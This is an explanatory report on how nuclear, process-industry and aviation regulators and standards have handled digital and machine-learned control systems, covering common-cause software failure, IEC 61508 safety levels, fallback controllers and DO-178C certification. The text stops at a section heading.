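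AI could matter more by making expertise cheaper. AI systems can already draft control programs with a small fraction of the usual labour, as the ABB system described earlier does, and similar tools might build and maintain models of individual plants. This would remove a constraint that helped keep predictive control in refineries, so food factories and waterworks could afford it. However, AI would still need data to build these models, and the most informative experiments are the most likely to push a plant beyond its current operating limits. Years of ordinary records are a weak substitute because a well-run plant stays close to its set points nearly all the time.

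Most industrial predictive controllers already learn from data, in that engineers fit their models to plant tests. These models often have a very simple form, with one number for how strongly the pressure responds to the valve, one for the delay and one for the speed of the response. Someone who isn't a control specialist can judge whether those numbers are plausible, but nobody can check a neural network that way. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) lists the difficulty of analysing black-box models among the obstacles in chemical plants, along with the supply of data and integration with existing controllers. It also reports successful applications to reactors and other processes, though the crystallisation tutorial notes that most such work has been shown only in simulation.

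Operators' trust and the question of who is responsible for an accident seem to have changed little since 1984. Operators who switch off a predictive controller because it made an odd but correct move are unlikely to be more patient with a model whose reasoning they can't see. AI that explains a controller's choices in plain language might help if the explanations are accurate.

The likely pace of adoption depends on what machine learning replaces. If learned protective relays took as long as digital ones did to reach half of the transmission lines, a product first sold in 2027 would reach that share in about 2049. Refineries that already run predictive control could move faster, because their engineers could replace the fitted model with a learned one and keep the limits, the PID loops and the operators' screens. Each change might take months, and thousands of predictive controllers were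 already running in 1999.

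## Why nuclear plants took decades to adopt digital control

All 104 power reactors running in the United States in 2011 had analogue controls in their original designs, according to the trade magazine Nuclear News. Analogue equipment compares electrical signals directly in its circuits, without a program. In January 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) noted that much of the fleet still relies on it. Digital relays took about 22 years to become the majority on North American transmission lines, and the switch to digital reactor protection has taken far longer. Owners were putting off conventional software, which engineers understand much better than neural networks.

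### One bug in every channel

A reactor's protection system does the same job as the shutdown system on the pressure vessel. It compares readings from the reactor with safe limits and, if a reading passes its limit, inserts the control rods to stop the chain reaction. At the Oconee station in South Carolina, the system has four separate channels, each with its own power supply, and the reactor shuts down when any two detect a problem. H. M. Hashemian, founder of the instrumentation company AMS, describes the design in Nuclear Engineering International.

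The system fails only if at least three channels fail together. If each channel fails independently with probability p when called on, the chance of that is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

For p = 0.01, the chance of failure is about 4 in a million. Suppose all four channels run the same program, and one demand in 10,000 produces a combination of readings that the program handles wrongly. All four channels then make the same mistake, which raises the chance of failure to about 104 in a million, 26 times as high. A fifth channel running the same program wouldn't help.

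Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners, traces concern about common-cause failure in protection systems to the mid-1960s. Analogue channels can share faults too, but Dorman considers them less of a concern because they contain no software and can't combine as many functions in one device. Hashemian quotes the NRC as finding that quality assurance alone had not been enough to prevent common-cause failures, even in high-integrity digital systems.

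### The 1993 policy and its revision

The commissioners adopted a policy on this problem in 1993. An owner who wanted a digital protection system had to do four things:

- Look for weaknesses that would let one software fault defeat several of the plant's defences.
- Work out, for each accident in the plant's safety report, what would happen if the shared software failed at the same time.
- Where that failure could disable a safety function, provide a different means of doing the job that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. This backup did not have to be safety-grade equipment.
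- Give operators separate displays and manual controls in the main control room.

Four years later, an expert committee backed the policy in the National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997). It advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep assuming that software shared by several systems can fail in all of them at once. It also warned against counting two programs as different just because separate teams or companies had written them or they used different programming languages. The committee preferred different hardware and operating systems, and functional diversity, which means doing the same job in a different way, such as triggering the shutdown from another measurement.

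The 1993 policy required a backup wherever shared software could disable an important safety function, even if that failure added little to the risk of the whole plant. By 2022 the NRC's staff wanted to give owners another option, based on risk. But a risk calculation needs a failure probability, and Dorman told the commissioners that there was too little experience to estimate one for shared software. The staff's solution was to let the applicant assume a pessimistic value.

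Suppose, with invented figures, that an event that would damage the core unless the protection system acts happens once in 100 years, and that the applicant assumes the software fails one time in 1,000. Software failure would then add a one in 100,000 chance of core damage each year. That would equal the NRC's entire safety goal for core damage, as the National Research Council gives it, so the owner would still need a backup. A backup that fails one time in 100 would reduce the chance to one in 10 million. If the event happened only once in 100,000 years, the owner might not need a backup.

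The commissioners approved the change on 25 May 2023, going further than the NRC's staff had recommended (Veil, 2023, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, had asked for risk calculations to apply to the separate displays and manual controls as well. The staff had refused because, without those controls, operators couldn't take over by hand if the software failed. The approved text nevertheless uses risk to decide which functions need those displays and controls, and lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant is as safe overall.

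### Oconee and Limerick

Oconee was the first American station to replace its whole protection system with a digital one. In May 2000 the NRC cleared the Teleperm XS, a digital platform from the French company Areva, for use in American plants, and Duke Energy, Oconee's owner, began planning its upgrade the same year. Duke applied in 2006 but withdrew the application because Areva was still designing the software and hardware. It applied again in January 2008, and the NRC approved the upgrade two years later, after 142 document submissions and four audits. Duke scheduled the three installations for April 2011, April 2012 and October 2013 (Ray, 2011, *Implementation Phase of the Digital I&C Upgrade to Oconee Nuclear Station*). On that schedule, the upgrade would take about 13 years from the start of planning, including two years for the successful review.

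Hashemian mainly blames Duke and Areva for the length of that review. Areva proposed to test the software with a simulation tool that the NRC had not examined, and the companies gave too little information about their alternatives to the usual methods. The NRC was also writing new guidance during the review, and Areva had to explain the changes it had made to the platform since 2000.

NRC (2010) described the approval as the first for an integrated digital protection system, but other owners were slow to follow. The next comparable project was at Limerick in Pennsylvania, whose two reactors started commercial operation in 1986 and 1990. Its owner, Constellation, applied in September 2022 to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. The NRC approved the plan more than three years later, on 2 January 2026, even though it had streamlined the review route that Limerick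 used. The approval letter, *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), lists 30 letters supplementing the application. One of them replaced the whole application because Constellation had put confidential information in the public version.

Constellation still has to complete earthquake, environmental and electromagnetic tests of critical components before it restarts the first Limerick unit with the new system. Constellation (2026) puts the cost at $167 million and plans to install the equipment during coming refuelling outages. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) describes a second system, running on a different platform, that duplicates the most important protection functions to guard against common-cause failure.

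### Olkiluoto 3

Digital control can also delay a new plant by years. Construction of Olkiluoto 3, a 1,600-megawatt reactor in Finland, began in 2005, with startup planned for 2009. That year, the Finnish, French and British regulators questioned whether the parts of its Teleperm control system were independent of one another. The Finnish regulator, STUK, also required an automatic hardwired backup in case the digital systems failed completely.

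STUK, Finland's nuclear regulator, approved the overall design of Olkiluoto 3's control system in April 2014, after what Areva called four years of "exchanges" with the plant's owner, TVO, according to World Nuclear News' *Olkiluoto 3 startup pushed back to 2018*. By then the project was about seven years late, and Dalton (2014), in *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System*, lists checking the control system's documentation as one reason. STUK still wanted more analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Equipment tests started in 2016. TVO had to modify the automation again during commissioning, mostly on the turbine side, which caused a further delay, according to World Nuclear News' *Automation adjustments delay OL3 grid connection*. The reactor entered regular service in 2023.

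It isn't possible to say how many of the 14 years of delay were due to digital control. The planned start had already slipped to 2013 by mid-2010, when Areva was still blaming a slow start to the pipework. The companies also disagreed about whose fault the later delays were. POWER's *Latest Olkiluoto EPR Delay Puts Project 8 Years Behind Original Schedule* reported TVO's complaint that the control system's design "has not proceeded as planned". The builders, Areva and Siemens, blamed disagreements with TVO.

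### Plants that started out digital

Other countries adopted digital control much earlier than the United States, mostly by building it into new reactors. Canada did so in the early 1970s because the power level in its reactor design tends to oscillate and needs continuous control. France used more digital equipment in each generation of its standardised plants and made the N4 series, first built at Chooz, completely digital. In Japan, the Ohi 3 reactor started commercial operation with digital systems in 1992, and a digitally controlled plant at Kashiwazaki followed a few years later. Britain used digital systems throughout Sizewell B, which started up in 1995. The National Research Council described all of these in 1997, when American plant owners were still arguing with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about how to license digital retrofits.

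Regulators in those countries worried about shared software too. Britain required a hardwired backup at Sizewell B, as Finland later did at Olkiluoto, so a demand for backups doesn't explain why America was slower. The other countries were building reactors in the 1980s and 1990s, and a new plant needs a control system anyway. Designing a backup into a new plant is also easier than adding one to a 1970s control room. France could spread the cost of approving a design over a series of similar plants, while the NRC reviewed each American upgrade individually.

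### Why American owners waited

Owners gave several reasons for keeping analogue protection systems, some better supported by evidence than others. *Technical Specification Surveillance Interval Extension of Digital Equipment in Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and two other national laboratories, lists them: design changes cost more than replacing a failed part with an identical one, software in safety systems is hard to qualify, and engineers were comfortable with the equipment they knew.

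In 1998, Duke installed a digital version of the system that runs its Oconee nuclear plant from day to day, but the protection system had to wait until 2011. The same company and engineers made both changes, so comfort with analogue equipment can't explain the 13-year gap. This pattern was common. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades* (2018) reported that the industry had spent 20 years digitising systems with no safety role, such as turbine and feedwater control.

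Two differences between the systems could explain the gap. Owners can usually change a system with no safety role without NRC approval, while a new protection system requires a change to the plant's licence. The financial gains also differ. According to the trade magazine POWER, component failures in Oconee's old control system had often caused two reactor shutdowns a year, while failures of the new equipment caused none. Every avoided shutdown earns money. A protection system rarely has to act, so a better one mostly saves on maintenance and testing.

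Uncertainty about the NRC's review seems to have mattered more than the review's direct cost. In 1997 some owners told a National Research Council committee that they allowed six months to a year, and between half a million and several million dollars, for the review of a major change. NRC staff disputed those figures. But an idle plant could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, so an owner who had already scheduled an outage had good reason to fear a late approval. The committee concluded that uncertainty and the extra cost it caused were a major reason for owners' reluctance. Still, fewer than half of nuclear firms (39%) named a lack of regulatory progress as the biggest challenge in a later survey for Nuclear Energy Insider's *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization*.

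Digital control was a weak investment even with a smooth review. Schumacher's illustrative figures for Limerick are a capital cost of $70 million to $120 million and a payback period of 12 to 15 years, which implies savings of very roughly $6 million to $8 million a year. At that rate, a cost of $167 million would take 20 to 30 years to recover, and the two reactors' licences expire in 2044 and 2049. The $167 million may cover a different amount of work from Schumacher's estimate, and Constellation could apply to run the reactors for longer. Still, few companies would make such an investment if they could easily keep the old system.

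Plant owners could keep their analogue controls for a long time. Idaho National Laboratory says the controls still work reliably, but spare parts and people who can maintain them are getting scarce. Extending licences to 60 or 80 years made the shortage worse, but it also gave owners more years to recover the cost of an upgrade. The shortage is therefore a better explanation for why owners eventually upgraded than for why they waited.

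### Whether the delay made plants safer

Evidence that the delay prevented an accident is hard to find. Digital protection systems were running in at least seven other countries by 2010, but a good record there can't settle whether American caution was necessary. To show with 99% confidence that shared software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers would need about 46,000 demands without a failure. If 200 digital reactors each had one automatic shutdown a year, reaching that number would take 230 years.

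The evidence that the delay caused harm is also weak. A shutdown caused by a faulty control system is a demand on the protection layers, much like the unexpected closing of the vessel's outlet valve, so Oconee's new control system probably did make the plant safer. But the licensing process didn't delay that system, and the equipment whose replacement it did delay was still working reliably. One American operator told Nuclear Energy Insider that moving from analogue to digital had cut the output lost to unplanned outages by 95%, but the operator was arguing for looser rules at the time, and lost output isn't a measure of danger.

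Requiring a backup for digital protection systems probably did more for safety than delaying their adoption. A backup helps however quickly owners install the new system, and Britain had a digital plant with a backup in 1995. The American delay came largely from separate reviews of every project, owners' fear of those reviews, and the small gains from switching, none of which makes a protection system less likely to fail.

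The NRC loosened its policy even though its staff said in 2022 that they couldn't measure how often shared software fails. The commissioners decided to accept a different kind of argument 30 years after the first policy, and they could have done so earlier or not at all. The 2024 ADVANCE Act and a 2025 presidential order now press the NRC to work faster, so the next such decision could come sooner.

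### What regulators say about AI

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators sort uses of AI by how autonomous the AI is and how serious its failure would be. The hardest cases combine high autonomy with serious consequences, such as AI-optimised control and protection. People may not have time to check the output before it takes effect, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to contain its failures.

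The regulators state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance about most AI systems. They think the consequences of failure may be so severe in some uses that an owner would find AI very hard to justify. The old worry was that identical software could cause the same failure in several channels of one reactor. The regulators extend this worry to whole fleets, since several stations that use the same AI system could suffer the same failure.

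In one example, an AI system studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip shuts down the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. The AI system has made an accident more likely, even though it only gives advice and is separate from any certified system.

The NRC doesn't think it needs new rules for AI. In October 2024 it finished reviewing its regulations and more than 500 guides, and its staff found them generally sufficient for AI, with some points to clarify. It is now working with France's nuclear regulator and GRS, a German technical organisation that advises on reactor safety, to develop a way to assess AI tools that analyse text, such as reports of equipment failures. The NRC has also studied machine learning for planning inspections. Staff at Diablo Canyon in California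 use a generative AI tool to search the station's documents. In April 2026 the Nuclear News page *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* linked to news that the US Department of Energy had completed a trial of Everstar's AI tool for licensing work.

None of these uses involves moving a valve or a control rod. When a member of the public asked whether the NRC was considering AI that would automatically withdraw control rods as the fuel is used up, the NRC replied only that it was preparing for possible future applications.

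A learned controller might eventually win approval under the 2023 policy, which lets an applicant assume that shared software fails and show that the plant can cope, without having to prove how reliable the software is. The three regulators likewise expect confidence in AI to come mainly from the systems around it. The owner would have to pay for both the learned controller and a conventional system good enough to take over from it. American owners did not replace analogue protection with ordinary software until spare parts ran short, and a learned controller would have to offer them a much larger gain.

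## What functional safety certification covers, and where its scope ends

The owner of an American nuclear plant needs the NRC's approval before installing a new protection system. The owner of a chemical plant usually follows published standards instead, brings in an independent assessor and keeps the evidence for the authorities. Manufacturers use IEC 61508 to develop and certify equipment for any industry, such as a shutdown controller. Plant owners and their contractors use IEC 61511, the version for process plants, to decide which safety functions a plant needs, build them from certified equipment and maintain them for 10 to 30 years. Both standards apply to individual safety functions, and the certificate for a shutdown controller doesn't cover the ordinary control system beside it.

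### From a hazard to a safety function

The work starts with a hazard study, often a HAZOP, the section-by-section review described earlier. Team members combine a quantity, such as flow or pressure, with a guide word, such as "none", "more" or "reverse". For the pressure vessel, "more pressure" leads them to ask what could push the pressure too high. In Lundteigen's example, the cause is an outlet valve that closes by mistake, the result is an explosion, and the existing protections are the control system, the automatic shutdown and the relief valve. The team then asks for a calculation of whether those protections are enough.

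The usual calculation is a layers of protection analysis (LOPA). Engineers repeat the multiplication shown earlier for every event that could start the accident, then add the results. In Lundteigen's example, the total is one overpressure in 833 years, but the owner will accept no more than one in 10,000 years. The team adds another shutdown function, which opens a valve to the flare and fails one time in 20. This reduces the total to one in about 16,700 years. That chance of failure falls in the lowest grade, SIL 1, so the designers build the new function to the SIL 1 rules.

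The total includes only the events that someone thought to list. Their frequencies come from company rules of thumb, reliability handbooks and experience of how plants have run, which may not describe a plant run by a learned optimiser.

### Rules that tighten with the grade

The grade also determines how the designers must work. IEC 61508 contains tables of techniques, each with a marking for every SIL. Engineers must use the techniques marked mandatory, and must explain why if they leave out one marked "highly recommended". The table below gives three examples from Lundteigen and the 2010 edition's one row on AI.

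| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting each step of development | mandatory | mandatory | mandatory | mandatory |
| Automatic checks of error-prone code | no marking | no marking | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Mathematical specification (one of several options) | no marking | recommended | recommended | recommended |
| AI-based fault correction | no marking | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |

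Many of these rules are meant to keep programs simple enough for a person to check. ABB's safety controller, for instance, doesn't allow loops in the text-based language that engineers use to program safety functions. A neural network with thousands of weights is very different from the programs these rules were written for.

An independent assessor then reviews the work. IEC 61511 sets out five stages for this review, and the ones before start-up and at regular intervals while the plant is in use, for example every five years, are mandatory. Lundteigen says that one or two people typically prepare for a few days and spend a day or two on site. They spot-check the main documents, such as the hazard study and the LOPA. Reviewers working this way could easily miss a mistaken assumption about how often the shutdown system has to act.

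After start-up, the owner has to evaluate every proposed change to the safety system, including its logic, firmware and the pressure at which it acts. If a change could affect safety, the engineers have to return to an earlier step, sometimes as far back as the hazard study. If the system used a machine learning model that its maker retrained every few months, each new version would set off this process. Staff also record failures, and engineers use the records to recalculate how reliable each function is. If a function is not reliable enough, they test it more often or replace parts.

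### AI in the 2010 edition

The current edition's row on AI covers only fault correction, meaning the use of AI to recover after something has gone wrong. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the row makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at every higher level. Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition doesn't permit AI, but by her own account of the markings, engineers may use a technique that is not recommended if they can justify it. The Analog Devices post also quotes a more favorable remark from Part 7 of the standard, that AI can efficiently support supervisory actions in diverse channels, which are built in different ways so that they don't share faults.

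In practice, the two readings probably lead to the same result. An assessor has to accept the justification, and engineers would struggle to write one, for reasons that Lundteigen takes from the properties the standard expects of safety software:

- Engineers write down what a conventional program must do and test it against that specification. A learned model's specification is implicit in its training data, so it is vaguer.
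- A reviewer can read a conventional program line by line and look for design faults, but can't do that with a trained model.
- A safety function has to do the same thing every time. A learned model may behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete, or if its performance declines over time.

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) adds that training a model on more and more ordinary data can pull it away from rare but real behaviour. This matters a great deal for a shutdown system, which exists to handle conditions that a well-run plant almost never meets. The report also warns that a model that keeps learning in service gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

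Safety engineers once raised similar objections to ordinary software. Before the 1980s, shutdown logic consisted of electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists argued that software was harder to understand, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change, and that there was no agreed method for developing it safely. The first edition of IEC 61508, published in 1998, set out such a method. This precedent gives some reason to expect that the rules will accommodate learned controllers too. However, the standard made software acceptable largely by restricting it until people could check it. A neural network restricted to that degree would lose most of its advantages, so assessors would have to accept a different kind of evidence.

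*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), agrees that engineers can't yet show that AI complies with conventional good practice and will need other safety arguments. British regulators normally look for conformity with recognised standards, it notes, but an owner can argue from first principles where no standard exists. The guidance recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and there is real uncertainty. A British plant owner can therefore legally propose a machine-learned safety function today, but would have to build the whole safety case without an accepted example to follow.

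### What the third edition changes

A third edition of IEC 61508 is close. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, reported the release of a committee draft in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) and predicted that some of it would make people very unhappy. The IEC put a later draft to national committees between February and May 2025. Voting on the new edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, an industry body, expects the edition in early 2027, according to its web page *Standards Development*. The page is out of date about the earlier drafts, but its forecast is consistent with a November vote.

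The new edition sorts software that people loosely call AI into three technology classes, an approach that ISO/IEC's 2024 report had already set out. The classes depend on whether engineers can show that the software is safe enough:

- **Class I:** Existing safety standards are sufficient to develop and review the software.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
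- **Class III:** Existing standards are not sufficient, and nobody can yet identify methods that would make up the difference.

The class depends on how well the process is understood as well as on the type of algorithm. ISO/IEC's report explains that a model can be transparent and complete enough to meet the usual requirements if scientists understand the relationship between its inputs and output. A formula fitted to the known physics of a vessel might therefore count as class I. A large neural network that controls a process nobody can model well would be class II at best.

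BSI, the British standards body, published drafts of the new edition for comment. The draft of Part 1 applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software that also meets ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification on AI in functional safety. The clause leaves out class III, although a note allows designers to give a SIL to the hardware that runs class III software. The draft of Part 3, which covers software, is less clear because it lists class III next to class II without explaining what that means. The final text may have resolved the difference.

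TS 22440 seems to be behind schedule. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, which will contain the requirements, as a new project in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC's timetable, the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which will contain examples, closed in April 2026. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, a manufacturer of a class II device will in theory have a route to compliance, but no finished requirements to meet.

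According to DIN, the German standards body, Part 1 will also cover AI tools that help people design and check safety functions. IEC's summary of Part 3 shows that the new IEC 61508 has an annex of requirements for development tools. Together they could start to clarify how an assessor should treat a shutdown program or hazard list that an AI system drafted.

The change will reach process plants later than equipment makers. The IEC 61511 collection that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contains the 2016 main text with a 2017 amendment. Plant owners mostly buy certified products, so a refinery may first encounter the new rules when a supplier offers a safety device that contains a class II model. The supplier would still have to show that the device fails rarely enough for its grade, and the third edition does not reduce the hours of testing this requires.

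### Below the lowest grade

The new classes matter only for software that performs a safety function. An optimiser that chooses set points usually has no SIL under either edition. Engineers may credit the ordinary control system with a tenfold cut in risk, which leaves it just below SIL 1. Process plants rely on separate protection layers for the rest of the risk reduction. The draft third edition excludes a system that can reduce risk to a tolerable level on its own with less than SIL 1.

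This arrangement works only as long as the estimate of how often those layers have to act stays true. Suppose that a surge from upstream reaches the pressure vessel once a year, and that the basic control system absorbs nine surges in ten. The shutdown system therefore has to act once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. It fails on 0.005 of those occasions, which is within the band for SIL 2, and the relief valve fails on 0.01. The expected frequency of a burst is

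0.1 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 5 in a million per year

The owner's limit is 10 in a million, which Lundteigen gives as typical for a single dangerous event on an offshore platform, so the vessel passes. The owner then installs a learned optimiser, which runs the vessel at a higher pressure to save energy. The control system now has too little room to absorb a surge, and every surge reaches the shutdown threshold:

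1 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 50 in a million per year

The risk is ten times higher than before and five times the limit. The shutdown system and the relief valve are as reliable as before, and every certificate is still valid. To get back under the limit, the owner could rebuild the shutdown function to fail only one time in 1,000, which would require SIL 3. Or the owner could restrict the optimiser so that the shutdown system has to act no more than once in five years.

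A careful owner would treat the optimiser as a change to the plant, reopen the LOPA and add a line for the events it might cause. But the formal change-management process Lundteigen describes covers the safety system, and installing the optimiser doesn't change that system, so an engineer could follow the process correctly and never look at the optimiser.

The owner can still find the problem afterwards, because plants normally record when their shutdown functions act. The chance of two or more shutdowns in three years is less than 4% at the old rate and about 80% at the new one, so anyone who compares the log with the hazard study should notice within a few years. The added risk of a burst over that time is small in absolute terms. The danger is greater at a plant where nobody makes that comparison, or where the optimiser works well for years and then causes several dangerous events during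 its first severe upset.

Owners can also collect evidence in advance. In this example, the limit allows 0.2 demands a year on the shutdown system and the plant already has 0.1, so the optimiser may add up to 0.1. By the formula for failure-free running, showing this with 99% confidence takes 46 plant-years in which the optimiser causes no demand. Twenty similar plants could collect that in a little over two years of closely supervised running. This is a realistic amount of testing, and far less than an owner would need if the learned controller were the only thing preventing a burst. The protection layers therefore make learned control easier to justify, provided that someone does this calculation.

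### Learned controllers already in closed loop

Companies already use learned controllers without a person approving each action, mostly where a mistake would be expensive but is unlikely to kill anyone.

The best-known example is the cooling of Google's data centres, where neural networks trained on sensor data began recommending equipment settings in 2016 and operators decided whether to apply them. In August 2018, Google's AI lab DeepMind reported that operators had found this took too much effort, and that the software now controlled the equipment directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose those with the lowest predicted use within safety limits. Energy savings rose from 12% at first to about 30% after nine months.

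That system moved from advisory mode to closed-loop control in around two years because approving good recommendations is tedious, as people who think slowness only delays automation would expect. However, the company owned both the software and the buildings, and it could design its own safeguards without consulting a certifier. A refinery owner who buys an optimiser from a supplier has neither advantage.

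A chemical plant has made a similar change. In March 2022, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and chemical manufacturer JSR announced that a learned controller had operated a distillation column for 35 days. Its developers trained it on a simulator using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. The controller set the valves directly while balancing product quality, the liquid level and the use of waste heat. Operators had done this by hand because conventional control methods couldn't manage it. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023, and Yokogawa reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control had.

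The trial is good evidence that the controller works but weak evidence that it is safe. By the same formula, 35 days without a dangerous failure shows with 99% confidence only that such failures happen less than about once a week. A full year without one would lower that limit to about once in 11 weeks, so the plant's safety case has to depend on its other protections.

The savings are also smaller where the existing controls are better. In 2022, researchers from DeepMind and the cooling company Trane reported that a learned controller used about 9% and 13% less energy than Trane's conventional controller at two commercial sites. JSR's controller replaced manual work, which left much more room for improvement.

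Cases like these are still unusual. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, write that controllers trained by reinforcement learning often do better than conventional ones in simulation but rarely reach production where safety is at stake. They think the main obstacle is that operators have no principled way to decide when a controller is ready. Their method searches a simulator for the conditions in which a controller fails, focusing on those that could change the decision. It then approves the controller, rejects it or reaches no decision. If it reaches no decision, a conventional controller runs the plant.

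Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper machine and a standard simulated chemical plant. They counted a controller as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of the conditions it might meet. With their method, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. A 4.4% error rate could be acceptable for an optimiser with independent protection behind it, but not for a shutdown function. In the paper machine test, the limits were on the paper's weight and moisture, so a failure would spoil paper rather than injure anyone. The statistical guarantee holds only for the mix of conditions that the engineers specify beforehand, which may not include an unexpected upset.

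### A conventional safety layer round a learned controller

Instead of proving a learned controller safe, engineers can surround it with conventional software that limits what it can do. ISO/IEC's 2024 report covers this as one of three uses of AI, and describes mechanisms that switch to another controller and a supervising function that keeps the system within safe limits. Google's cooling system worked this way. The software discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits that operators had set, and the local control system then checked them again. Operators could take over at any time, and conventional rules ran the cooling if the AI system stopped.

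On the pressure vessel, the layer might have two parts. One would restrict each instruction from the learned controller, for example by refusing a set point above 8.5 bar or a change of more than 0.1 bar in five minutes. The other would estimate where the pressure is heading:

expected pressure = pressure now + rate of rise × time needed to stop the rise

Suppose that a conventional controller needs three minutes to stop a pressure rise, and that it should take over if the pressure expected three minutes ahead is above 9.5 bar. If the pressure is 8.4 bar and rising by 0.2 bar a minute, the expected pressure is 9.0 bar, and the learned controller stays in charge. If it is rising by 0.5 bar a minute, the expected pressure is 9.9 bar, and the conventional controller takes over before the shutdown system has to act at 10 bar. The shutdown system and relief valve back up both controllers and have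 their own sensors.

This layer can solve the problem in the worked example if it catches nine in ten dangerous rises, which would bring demands on the shutdown system back from one a year to 0.1. Engineers are allowed to claim that much for ordinary control software, so the layer needs no SIL. If they want to claim more, it becomes a safety function and the full rules apply. Either claim is sound only if the layer doesn't share the learned controller's faults. If both read the same pressure sensor and it sticks at 8 bar, neither will detect the rise.

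The layer can also check only what someone decided to measure. A learned optimiser might save energy by raising and lowering the pressure many times a day within the permitted range. Repeated pressure changes can fatigue steel, and a weakened vessel could crack at a pressure that would trigger neither the supervising software nor the relief valve. Engineers can limit the number of pressure cycles, but only if they foresee the problem, as they must in the hazard study.

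The conventional controller can also have difficulty taking over, because the layer hands it control only when conditions are already unusual. If its engineers tuned it for steady running at 8 bar, it may respond badly to a fast rise at 8.4. An owner can test the handover regularly, but loses the optimiser's savings during each test. In a plant designed around the optimiser, the conventional controller might not be able to control the process at all.

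Limits also reduce savings, which gives people a reason to loosen them. DeepMind said that Google's operators had deliberately kept the software within a narrower range than necessary, giving up some savings for reliability. Managers under more pressure to save money could let the limits drift in the way Rasmussen described. Changing the threshold of a certified shutdown function requires a formal review, but changing a number in uncertified supervising software may take one engineer a few minutes. Owners could apply the same review to both, though they would lose some of the flexibility that made the optimiser attractive.

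Relying on a fallback controller is hardest in power grids and aircraft, which can't be made safe by stopping them, so the controller has to be good enough to run them on its own.

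## How aviation approves software, and what it will accept from machine learning

An aircraft has no separate shutdown system to fall back on, so aviation regulators approve the software that flies it. The main guidance for that software is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US industry body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. American and European regulators both accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Like the older guidance described earlier, it calls for a careful development process instead of a measured failure rate.

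### From the worst failure to the code

Before anyone writes code, engineers list the ways each function could fail and judge what each failure would do to the aircraft. The worst effect sets the design assurance level (DAL), which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
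| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | every high-level requirement |
| E | None | 0 | nothing |

The number of objectives rises most from level D to level C. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but someone other than the author has to check 30 of its total, against five at level C.

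From level C upwards, engineers write down what the software must do, break that into requirements detailed enough to program from, and write code for each one. They must then trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Tracing backwards catches functions that nobody asked for. If a line of code has no requirement behind it, the engineers must remove it, justify it or write the missing requirement.

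The tests provide a second check. Suppose a program raises the panels that slow an aircraft after landing if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has selected either idle or reverse thrust. At level C, one test that raises the panels runs every statement. Level B also requires a test in which they stay down. At level A, engineers must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests. If tests written from the requirements never run some of the code, that code does something the requirements don't mention.

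### Where a neural network breaks the chain

A network with five inputs, five outputs and five hidden layers of 50 units contains about 10,800 numbers set by training. The code that multiplies and adds them is short and easy to trace. But the network's behaviour comes from the numbers, and an engineer cannot trace the value of any one of them to a requirement.

Coverage tests also fail for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Full coverage therefore doesn't show how the network handles untested inputs. Developers also train a network on powerful computers but run it on a much smaller one in the aircraft, and small differences between the two computers can change its output.

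Often the detailed requirement never existed. An engineer can write that a camera system must find the runway, but can't specify which patterns of pixels make up a runway in fog. People use machine learning for such tasks because they can't write the rules, so the lack of requirements is most serious for the tasks that most need machine learning.

### Networks that copy a complete table

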